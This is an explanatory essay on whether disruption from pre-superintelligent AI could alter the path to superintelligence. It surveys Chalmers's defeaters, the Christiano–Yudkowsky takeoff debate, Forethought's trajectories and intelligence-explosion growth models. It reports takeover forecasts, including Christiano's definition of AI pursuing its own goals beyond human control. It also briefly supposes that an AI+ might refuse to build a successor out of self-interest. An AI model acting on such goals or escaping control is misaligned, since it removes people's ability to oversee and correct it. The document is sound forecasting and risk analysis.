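# Whether earlier AI advances could disrupt society enough to change the path to superintelligence

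## The assumption and the ways it could be false

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people, and large organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies say they are trying to. If it comes, it will follow a long run of intermediate AI (every system short of superintelligence, including today's). Some of those systems may put many people out of work, disrupt elections or shift the military balance. Governments, companies and voters might then respond in ways that change the path to superintelligence, meaning whether anyone builds it, who does, when, and under what conditions.

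In many accounts of the future, AI grows more capable while society stays roughly as it is now. Lizka writes in the forum post *The first type of transformative AI* that discussion of AI risk often seems to assume that the AI most worth preparing for will emerge in a "normal" world, one that earlier systems have not really transformed. The post introduces a longer article from the research group Forethought, *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which calls the extreme case the "silent intelligence explosion". In this scenario, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off a rapid run to superintelligence. The article argues that people who attend only to the final stage are implicitly betting on something close to this.

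The assumption is that either intermediate AI does not destabilise society, or superintelligence follows too soon afterwards for the disruption to affect it.

Both halves of the assumption appear in published arguments. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thinks an AI catastrophe could end the world while ordinary people are still waiting to buy self-driving cars. Governments can delay approving the cars, but the catastrophe needs no approval. On this view, society stays much the same until the end because regulation keeps earlier systems out of it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which predicts how states would behave if AI advanced quickly, relies on the other half. It treats new military capabilities and mass manipulation by weaker AI mainly as risks for a world where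 progress stalls before AI can automate AI research. It is not a pure case, since the superpowers in the model race each other and may go to war, but they are reacting to the prospect of superintelligence and hardly at all to damage that weaker systems have already done.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts that level at roughly that of the median human. Under the report's definition, a superintelligent system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must work perhaps ten times faster. AlphaGo does not qualify because it surpasses people only at the board game Go. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt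 and Wang, 2025) sets a lower bar, defining superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The difference matters because a higher bar puts superintelligence later, which leaves more time for disruption to change the path first.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human intellect could design better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers opens *The Singularity* with Good's argument and describes the view that each generation of machines then creates a more intelligent one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as AI driving its own progress so fast that years of advances happen in months or less. In the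 version that worries them most, AI systems act as extra research staff and produce better AI, which adds to the staff again. This loop is quickest in software, because a company can put an improved system back to work almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives his categories of takeoff by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can be over in minutes.

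A fast takeoff doesn't settle whether earlier AI could change the path to superintelligence, though people often assume it does. The answer depends on the interval between the first AI that destabilises society and superintelligence, and destabilising AI need not be anywhere near human level. If a fairly crude system wrecks the labour market for office work, AGI arrives six years later, and superintelligence follows AGI by six weeks, the takeoff is very fast but the interval is still more than six years.

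Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first demonstration to wide and effective use, and it can be slow even when the technology works. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the opposing view, that AI is a "normal technology". Proponents of that view expect diffusion to remain slow in high-consequence tasks because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce strict limits there. The paper replies that not everyone waits, and gives the example of one of the world's most influential websites, which pushed an untested update of its built-in AI straight to the public, with ugly results. Slow diffusion would help keep society stable, but it would do much less to hold back AI research, since a company can use its newest system for its own research without selling it.

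### Transforming, destabilising, changing the path

Destabilisation here means disruption large enough to impair or overturn existing political, economic or military arrangements. Writers often conflate the claim that AI destabilises society with the weaker claim that AI transforms it and the stronger claim that the disruption changes the path to superintelligence.

A society can change enormously and still keep its basic arrangements. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes one family of views as the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most of the tasks people now do, and some foresee near-complete automation of work, but they do not expect AI to overturn existing economic and geopolitical paradigms. This is the clearest version of the first half of the either/or. It is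 of limited help in defending the whole assumption, because its adherents generally expect slower AI progress and none of the radical capabilities that superintelligence implies.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, concludes in *Advanced AI possible futures* that today's systems, if widely adopted, could by themselves change how people work and remake cultural institutions, so that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". Even if AI does transform society in these ways, it doesn't follow that any government will fall or any alliance will break.

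Destabilisation also does not guarantee a different path. Suppose AI-written propaganda brings down a government, and the next government passes strict laws on political advertising but leaves the AI companies alone. Despite the political crisis, the same developers then build superintelligence when they would have anyway. To show that the path changes, one has to identify who responds to the disruption and how their response affects the people, money, chips or rules that AI development depends on.

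The path can also change without upheaval, for instance through quiet regulation or AI tools that help governments plan. The either/or covers only disruption, so showing it to be true would not establish that the world before superintelligence is fixed.

### A timing test

Whether disruption changes the path depends partly on how the interval (*I*) compares with the response lag (*L*), which is the time between a disruption and its effect on how people develop AI. The path stays unchanged if destabilisation never occurs, or if the lag is longer than the interval (*L* > *I*). This comparison is an informal way to organise the question, not a published theorem, and it needs some care in use.

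The interval must end when superintelligence would have arrived without any response to the disruption. Suppose AI-driven unemployment topples a government in 2030, when superintelligence is on course for 2033, and new limits take effect in 2032 and delay it to 2040. The interval is three years and the lag is two, so the limits arrive in time to change the path. Using the full ten years would wrongly include the delay that the limits themselves caused.

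The lag also depends on the type of response. A statute may take years, while a collapse in investment or a missile strike on a data centre could affect development within days. The lag that matters is that of the quickest response strong enough to make a difference. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force the world to handle major challenges far faster than human institutions are designed to. This is persuasive evidence of a long lag in legislatures, but much weaker evidence about armies and investors. Preparation can also shorten the lag, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to draw up measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. If a disruption never affects AI development, as with the propaganda laws, the lag is infinite and the assumption holds.

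People can also act before the disruption happens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI changes society smoothly, points out that awareness of possible disruption already affects public sentiment and expert debate, and may in turn influence decisions about AI. More broadly, the paper recommends modeling AI futures as branching paths that are both social and technical, which comes close to rejecting the assumption that society is a fixed backdrop to AI progress. It does not give a full procedure for building such scenarios.

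Slow progress only partly undermines the assumption. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly notes that states and societies may adapt if superintelligence develops slowly after AGI. More time makes a response before superintelligence more likely. But a society that adapts well may never be destabilised, and the assumption would then hold because of its first half. The assumption is weakest if progress is uneven, with some capability spreading too fast for people to adjust while superintelligence is still years away.

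### Five ways the path can change

Disruption could stop the development of superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model the rivalry between superpowers and finds that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. A string of serious accidents might create those conditions by convincing leaders in Washington and Beijing that they are more likely to lose control of superintelligence than to benefit from it. Both would then ban it out of self-interest.

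Disruption from earlier AI advances could delay superintelligence without changing the path to it. Genewein and colleagues argue that large, visible accidents, or credible near misses, could shift public opinion, liability rules and regulation until the next big increase in scale becomes politically, legally or commercially infeasible, even if it is still technically possible. A legislature might respond to such an accident by requiring a licence for every training run above a set amount of computing power. If licences took two years to obtain, development would follow the same path two years later.

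Disruption from earlier AI could speed up development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world risks setting off a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the others. A much weaker system could trigger one. For example, if one country used AI to break into another's military networks, the victim might decide that it must not come second again and triple its AI spending.

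Control of AI development could pass from companies to governments. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a race that is heavily state-sponsored and may become an entirely national project. After a cyberattack like the one just described, a government might take over the leading company's research. Defence officials, rather than executives, could then decide what the system is for, even if the researchers and data centres stayed the same.

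Disruption could also change the safety conditions under which superintelligence is built, even if the same company builds it in the same year. Genewein and colleagues stress that governance can steer AI development as well as slow it, and they list mandatory evaluations and incident reporting among the instruments. A government alarmed by an accident might send outside testers into the company to examine each new model before anyone puts it to work. Conditions can also get worse, since a developer who fears a rival may skip the tests.

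These changes can combine or counteract each other, so destabilising society does not necessarily slow AI development. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown after accidents or public backlash as a possible bottleneck, but add that economic pressure and international rivalry may override it. One shock can easily produce both the slowdown and the pressure against it. The licensing law in the example might slow companies at home while development moves to a country with weaker oversight, causing a delay, a change of developer and poorer safety. The effects can also come in sequence. In one ending of *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the lagging power attacks the leader's AI programme before it is too late, so rivalry first accelerates the work and then wrecks it. If the accelerations and delays cancel out, a forecaster could get the date of superintelligence right but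 be wrong about who built it and how safely.

### Why the answer matters

Plans for a world like today's may fail in one that AI has already changed. Lizka warns that if the assumption is wrong, most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless, or at least far less effective than it could have been. People might wish they had prepared to use enormous political will, to cope with governments that were not up to the job, or to run automated research on a large scale. Forethought compares priorities across three possible trajectories. On the silent path, the main decision-making institutions stay much as they are, so it makes sense to prepare to automate safety research and to leave many other problems until superintelligent AI can help with them. If AI remakes the economy first, quite different groups may be in charge by the time anyone can build AGI, and there may be nobody left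 to carry out an agreement that depends on today's officials and balance of power.

But if superintelligence does arrive in a world much like today's, years of preparing for mass unemployment or a new balance of power between major countries will have taken talent and money from safety research that was needed first. Forethought thinks the case for concentrating on that world is not very robust, though it doesn't consider doing so clearly wrong. It also thinks the scenario gets too much attention, partly because it is the easiest one to picture.

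## Arguments over whether weaker AI transforms the world first

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves society out. In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument as a series of premises and qualified each with the words "absent defeaters". This made explicit the unstated assumption that nothing along the way would stop people or their machines from building superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. In outline, the argument runs:

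1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. AI+ will follow AI soon after, absent defeaters.
3. AI++ will follow AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He chose long periods to be cautious, but they also leave time for major disruption in between. AI could cause twenty years of mass unemployment and war, and the second premise would still be true if AI+ arrived at the end of them.

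A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent superintelligence, because that would reduce the argument to the tautology that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. If machines cannot get much smarter than people, for example, one of the argument's premises is false, but that doesn't count as a defeater.

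Chalmers assumes that people who are able to do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are an unwillingness to build more intelligent systems, or active efforts to prevent them by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might also be unwilling, if it concluded that creating a successor was against its interests. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI+, but he can't exclude a global war or a technological accident that ends progress.

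He finds the argument for superintelligence plausible and thinks it is most likely to fail because of motivational defeaters, in which someone decides against building it, though it is "far from obvious" to him that there will be any defeaters. He is also inclined to take defeaters more seriously than technical obstacles such as diminishing returns, in which each gain in intelligence produces a smaller gain in the next generation.

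Chalmers says little about whether weaker AI would give people a reason to decide that. He notes that artificial systems might themselves cause disasters, and that most people may turn against the project as it nears completion. He also reports that participants in a discussion at the West Point military academy generally agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

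An arms race of that kind is not a defeater in Chalmers's sense, because it pushes the work forward. A government takeover of the leading company or a change in safety rules is not a defeater either. A crisis could therefore change who builds superintelligence and how safely they build it, while all of Chalmers's premises remain true.

### Christiano's case for upheaval first

The best-known argument that weaker AI will transform the world first comes from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first because it is easier to work out how to make, and that the same should be true of AGI. A system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent AI would still bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities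 almost as great, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

The same reasoning applies to each predecessor, which has a slightly worse predecessor of its own, so the effects should build up over a series of systems. Christiano contrasted this with what he thought other people imagined, a world much like that of 2018 except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

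Most of the dispute is about whether a slightly worse AI system is only slightly less useful. It might be far less useful, just as a bridge that spans nine tenths of a river carries no traffic. Christiano's opponents often point to chimpanzees, whose brains are not so different from human ones but who have never built anything like a civilisation. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas AI companies try to make each system useful and should therefore find most of the value of a weaker one. Critics also cite the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as anyone else's. Christiano thinks his answer still applies to that case, but less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technological skill.

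He offered a test to separate the two views. If takeoff is slow, world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year. At the recent rate of roughly 3%, doubling takes more than twenty years.

Passing the test would not by itself guarantee four years of warning. Output could grow by 3% a year for three years and then by 83% in the fourth, doubling over four years with only one unusual year. But Christiano also predicted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and this sequence would fail that condition. Together, the predictions describe an economy that grows faster than any in history for several years before it doubles in a single year. That would very likely have political consequences.

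Christiano was less sure that the consequences would be useful. He expected policymakers to have only a few years to understand AI and respond to it, in a world that was changing very quickly. He warned that people could easily fail to use that time unless they prepared. In terms of the timing test, he argued that there would be an interval but did not promise that it would be longer than the response lag.

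He was also uncertain about the order. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he gave about a 30% chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. He gave a 10–20% chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky expects.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky summed up his view as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply. He accepts that AI improves along smooth trends for long periods, and he is willing to extrapolate them while they last. But he thinks weaker systems may lack the capabilities that matter most, and that those capabilities won't necessarily arrive gradually. If they appear all at once, world output could stay close to its usual trend until a system arrives that no longer depends on the human economy.

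Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. Brains grew over millions of years with little effect on the rest of the planet, and then one species began to change all of it. People can usually find a measure that was rising smoothly all along, such as brain size, but he argues that they tend to identify the right one only afterwards. For AI, a system's error in predicting text might fall steadily while its ability to run a research project goes from useless to excellent, and a company tracking only the error would get no warning of that change.

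Customs, laws and infrastructure could also keep a useful technology from having much economic effect. Yudkowsky thought the self-driving technology of 2021 was already good enough to earn $10 billion a year if people built new cities around it, but nobody was building them.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, added that several things must happen in sequence for Christiano's prediction to come true. World output must double over four years and later double in a single year, so AI capable of producing that growth has to exist before any catastrophe. Businesses would then have to use it on an enormous scale. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance of all this far below 30%.

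Yudkowsky also objected to how Christiano described the disagreement. Christiano had said that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact at a later date, and that it is "sooner" only relative to superintelligence. He was right about the dates, but whether disruption can change the path depends on how long before superintelligence it comes. Disruption in 2045 would be early enough to change it if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2055.

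Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to identify predictions on which they differed. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and said Yudkowsky's view seemed to make bad predictions about many everyday events. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for school students. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by the end of 2025 at less than 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Yudkowsky said early success there would be evidence for his view, and huge increases in GDP would be evidence for Christiano's.

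In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By Yudkowsky's and Christiano's own estimates, this result was at least four times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. It is good evidence that an ability can arrive well ahead of the trend Christiano was extrapolating, but weaker evidence about the economy, because he had said in the same discussion that a gold medal could come well before massive economic effects.

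### Whether GDP is the right thing to watch

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objects to defining predictions about AI by economic growth, as many people do. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. Kokotajlo thinks the more important date is the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent an AI catastrophe. That point could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thinks it will probably come before.

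His objection implies that steady GDP shows neither that society is stable nor that there is plenty of time left to act. A coup can replace a government in a day and hardly affect the year's output. A new technology can even reduce measured output at first, as one reader of Kokotajlo's argument pointed out, while businesses spend money on reorganising around it. But if the point of no return comes before any visible disruption, the public will react too late to affect the outcome. Kokotajlo's order of events would then support the second half of the assumption, even if the disruption that followed was enormous.

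When Kokotajlo and Christiano compared estimates, Kokotajlo put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 70%, or about 85% if takeoff speed was measured by world output. The difference suggests that they disagreed partly about how to measure takeoff speed.

A forum essay, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, explains how gradual progress in AI could produce a sudden change in GDP. It divides the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. At first the AI part is so small that it can grow fast for years without much effect on the total. By the time its growth shows up in the GDP figures, the AI part is close to overtaking the rest.

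One reply to the essay works through the arithmetic, assuming that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total has risen by about 98% over those four years. That is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so Christiano's prediction would come true.

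The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI output rises tenfold every year and human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. At that point, total output has risen by only 12.5% over the previous four years. AI improves steadily in both cases, without a sudden breakthrough, but only the first case gives the world several years of rapid growth before the explosion.

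Perfect substitution may also be the wrong assumption. A commenter on the same essay thought the dispute depended on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If AI instantly does half of a lawyer's work and the lawyer must still do the rest, their output can at most double. Gains would stay modest until AI could do nearly the whole job, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects. The commenter said that changing their mind on this point would make slow takeoff look likely.

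By 2025 people were arguing about whether takeoff had started. A commentator who posts as Teortaxes told machine-learning researchers that, by Christiano's definition, the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff. Another participant replied that takeoff would be fast by that definition, and that recent progress made this look more likely. A slow takeoff requires companies to deploy powerful systems widely for long enough to double the economy, and there isn't time for that if superintelligence is only a few years off. Daily life looked ordinary to both of them. Nobody could tell from GDP figures which of them was right, because the first stage of a slow takeoff looks much like the whole period before a fast one.

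### Christiano's view in late 2026

Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of AI taking over by late 2029. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the full lecture. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody, including the US president, able to stop them. He would put the chance at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go at full speed.

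Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had been less worried two months earlier, in September, when he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Over the next two months, he also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would accelerate and keep accelerating from 50% to about two thirds, though he said the data were poor.

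AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Paul Christiano's mind. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if machine learning research advanced as quickly. That field is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more investment. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), quotes him as saying that progress in AI development itself seems to have roughly doubled in speed over the last 6–12 months. He based this partly on a study of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

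In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If that happens, his 2018 prediction will almost certainly have failed in the sense that matters here, because world output has not come close to doubling since 2022. Output could still double in four years afterwards, if businesses take a while to put superintelligence to use, but that would be too late to serve as a warning.

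He has acknowledged that AI moved far faster than he expected, but that doesn't refute his idea that slightly worse versions come first. Infobae reports that he cited a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, on which AI did acceptable work less than 2% of the time a year ago and about 40% of the time now. The worse versions did come first, but so close together that businesses had little time to adopt one before the next appeared.

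His current forecast also depends on how people respond to AI. The coin flip assumes the world goes as fast as it can, but he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secret. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Even a timely response could therefore fail without adequate security.

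### Forethought's three trajectories

Forethought distinguishes trajectories by what AI changes first. The first, the silent intelligence explosion, is close to Yudkowsky's picture. In the second, the "turbocharged economy", AI takes on larger and larger tasks across many industries. Research speeds up everywhere but still needs humans, some people become enormously rich, and many others lose their jobs. People learn by trial and error how to manage AI agents of about human ability. The intelligence explosion comes later, in a society that has had practice with advanced AI but may also be in turmoil.

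In the third trajectory, "epistemics first", AI begins by changing how people find information and make decisions. It becomes part of search engines, social platforms and government offices, and works mostly in the background. If the systems are trustworthy, leaders could understand their situation far better than anyone can today, and large groups could reach agreements that they can't reach now. The same systems could also mislead everyone who relies on them. In this trajectory, AI changes the path to superintelligence with little or no upheaval.

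Forethought considers two reasons for planning mainly around the silent trajectory. First, AGI may come too quickly, or too abruptly, for other uses of AI to develop and spread. Second, each person who prepared for this trajectory might have an unusually large effect, because few others would be working on the problem, the stakes would be extremely high, and the strategic situation would be fairly predictable.

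Forethought answers the first objection by arguing that today's systems already seem close to being able to power important transformations. Technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so systems just short of AGI should be capable of a great deal. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough, even after years of delay. On leverage, Forethought thinks the other trajectories offer special opportunities too, and that in practice people often aren't well placed to help if the explosion is silent.

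The reply on leverage seems sound, at least as a reason not to put all effort into one scenario. The reply on speed is incomplete, because a technology can improve very quickly without any large jumps. The point about adoption partly addresses this, but how much depends on how long each system remains the best available. Suppose a new generation of AI normally appears once a year, and automated research then fits ten years of progress into one. Each generation would last about five weeks, so a hospital would barely have begun the process of buying one system before the next appeared.

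Forethought also argues that people can influence the order. For example, governments and funders could invest in AI that helps people coordinate, or encourage its adoption, while leaving alone the work that leads most directly to superintelligence. If the silent trajectory is likely but not inevitable, this might be enough to avoid it. But most of these tools would run on the same general models that companies are trying to turn into AGI. Selling more of these tools would help fund the next model, so an effort to change the order could also shorten the time available.

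Another argument for working on the early changes is that only people alive now can affect the first transformation. People in later years can work on later problems, probably in greater numbers and with much more help from AI. People now can also predict the first transformation more accurately than later ones.

### Order and speed

Many forecasters who seem to disagree about the order of events mainly disagree about speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a greater than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that aims to automate all work, put the chance at around 20%. Those figures alone don't show what else AI will have changed by then.

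Erdil's disagreement about the order of events is clearer in an earlier conversation, Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, where he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected explosive economic growth but thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did the accompanying changes in farming, transport, law and finance. If AI develops the same way, it can't get far ahead of the economy, because its progress depends on the economy changing too. The assumption that the rest of society stays fixed while AI advances would then be false, however long AGI took.

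The date of superintelligence does not by itself determine whether weaker AI disrupts society first. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Yet he has argued for a year and a half that current models are poor at learning on the job, and he thinks it naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. If he is right on both points, much of the workforce could still be in its old jobs shortly before superintelligence. But if a model that learns well on the job arrives in 2027, mass unemployment could begin two or three years before 2030, which might leave enough time for an election, though perhaps not for a treaty.

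The arguments about order depend on how much AI can contribute to its own development before it is very useful to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo think it could contribute a great deal. Christiano's 2018 argument and Besiroglu's comparison both suggest that AI's usefulness in AI research and in other work should rise together, since an AI good enough to run a research laboratory ought to be valuable in other workplaces. The weak point in that reasoning is that AI companies can use a new system on the day it's ready, while their customers have to test it, buy it and reorganise around it. A company that improves its systems fast enough could reach superintelligence during that delay.

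There may also be no great change for some time. In *AI #194*, thezvi advises readers to prepare both for the world to go crazy in 2027 and for things to still look mostly normal in 2029. A normal 2029 would be evidence against the shortest forecasts, but it would not show whether upheaval or superintelligence will come first after that.

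## Growth models of the time between disruptive AI and superintelligence

Economists have a standard equation for how fast technology improves, and researchers have adapted it to AI that does its own research. The adapted equation gives rough estimates, in months or years, that can be used to help judge whether a company could reach superintelligence while its customers are still testing earlier systems.

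### From an equation to an interval

The equation is:

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·R^λ

A is the level of software, which many models measure as the amount of useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If it is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder new ideas become to find once the easy ones are gone.

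While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI does all of it, R rises with A even without more chips, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, continues at a steady rate if they are equal, and slows down if β is greater. In many papers, the question is whether the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

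Suppose the first doubling of A after full automation takes 12 months, and superintelligence is ten doublings away, roughly a thousandfold improvement. If λ−β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before, and all ten take about 70 months. If λ−β is 0, they take 120 months. If it is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the total is 242 months.

Suppose AI destabilises society on the day it takes over AI research, and the response affects AI development one, three or ten years later. These lags are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the comparison.

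| λ−β | Time for ten doublings | One-year lag | Three-year lag | Ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 months | In time | In time | Too late |
| 0 | 120 months | In time | In time | Dead heat |
| −0.2 | 242 months | In time | In time | In time |

The assumption that disruption comes too late to matter clearly holds in only one of the nine cases. But the example's assumptions allow a lot of time between disruption and superintelligence. If society stays stable until the fifth doubling, the accelerating case leaves only 23 months, so a response that takes three years would come too late. All the times are also proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if that takes three months instead of twelve, the 70 months shrink to about 17.

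The intervals in the table could also be too short, because they start when AI does all AI research. A weaker system could have caused mass layoffs or a military crisis years earlier, and the equation for fully automated research leaves out those years.

Nobody knows whether ten is the right number of doublings, and it's unclear what should be doubling. Chan and colleagues find it frustrating that A combines two kinds of progress, doing old tasks more cheaply and doing new ones, with no agreed way to weigh them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) objects that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion of labour, because the number of copies of the same researcher grows but the copies don't get any cleverer. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

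### What published estimates imply

Chan and colleagues work through a case with estimates from real data. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages for three fields of AI research, and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, which is how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing power needed for training. In this case, progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about 17 months. Ten doublings take about 18 months, so a response would arrive in time if it took one year but not if it took three.

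A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Capping λ at 1 and keeping its ratio to β the same lengthens the ten doublings only slightly, to about 22 months. The starting pace matters more. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year, which means it doubles every 7.6 or 4.6 months. With the slower pace and the capped λ, ten doublings take just over three years, so the three-year response arrives at about the same time as superintelligence.

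The value of r is even less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the main estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who asked in 2025 whether progress would accelerate once AI did all AI research, put r between 1 and 4. A study of computer chess gives 0.83, two studies of computer vision give 1.2 and 1.26, and one of language models gives 1.89. The ranges around the chess and vision estimates all include values above and below 1, so they allow for either an explosion or a fizzle.

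Tadepalli also thinks the standard equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency, the research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. With gains in capability alone, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce never grows.

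He measures capability with the time horizons published by METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still had to do.

His central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. He made 200,000 random draws of the inputs from their plausible ranges, and 49% produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The outcome depended heavily on the speed of efficiency progress, with explosions in none of the slowest fifth of draws and 85% of the fastest fifth.

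With returns so close to 1, progress would not speed up or slow down much. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency doubles about every nine months. If that pace continued, ten doublings would take seven and a half years. The published evidence is therefore compatible with both 18 months and seven and a half years. A response that took three years would be far too late in the first case but years early in the second.

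### Models that start before full automation

The most useful models of this interval begin while people still do much of the work. The best known is Davidson's 2023 model, which estimated how long AI would take to get from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. His central estimate was about three years. AI that can do a fifth of all tasks could plausibly put a great many people out of work, so destabilisation might begin during those three years. They end at roughly human level, though, so the full interval also includes the time from there to superintelligence.

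Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest. It combined growth in computing power with AI's contribution to software and chip research, and with his settings it predicted AGI in 2040. AI Futures (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that updated inputs move the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

AI Futures' newer model begins with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the coders at a leading AI project. The next stage is a system that matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The last stage runs from that system to superintelligence.

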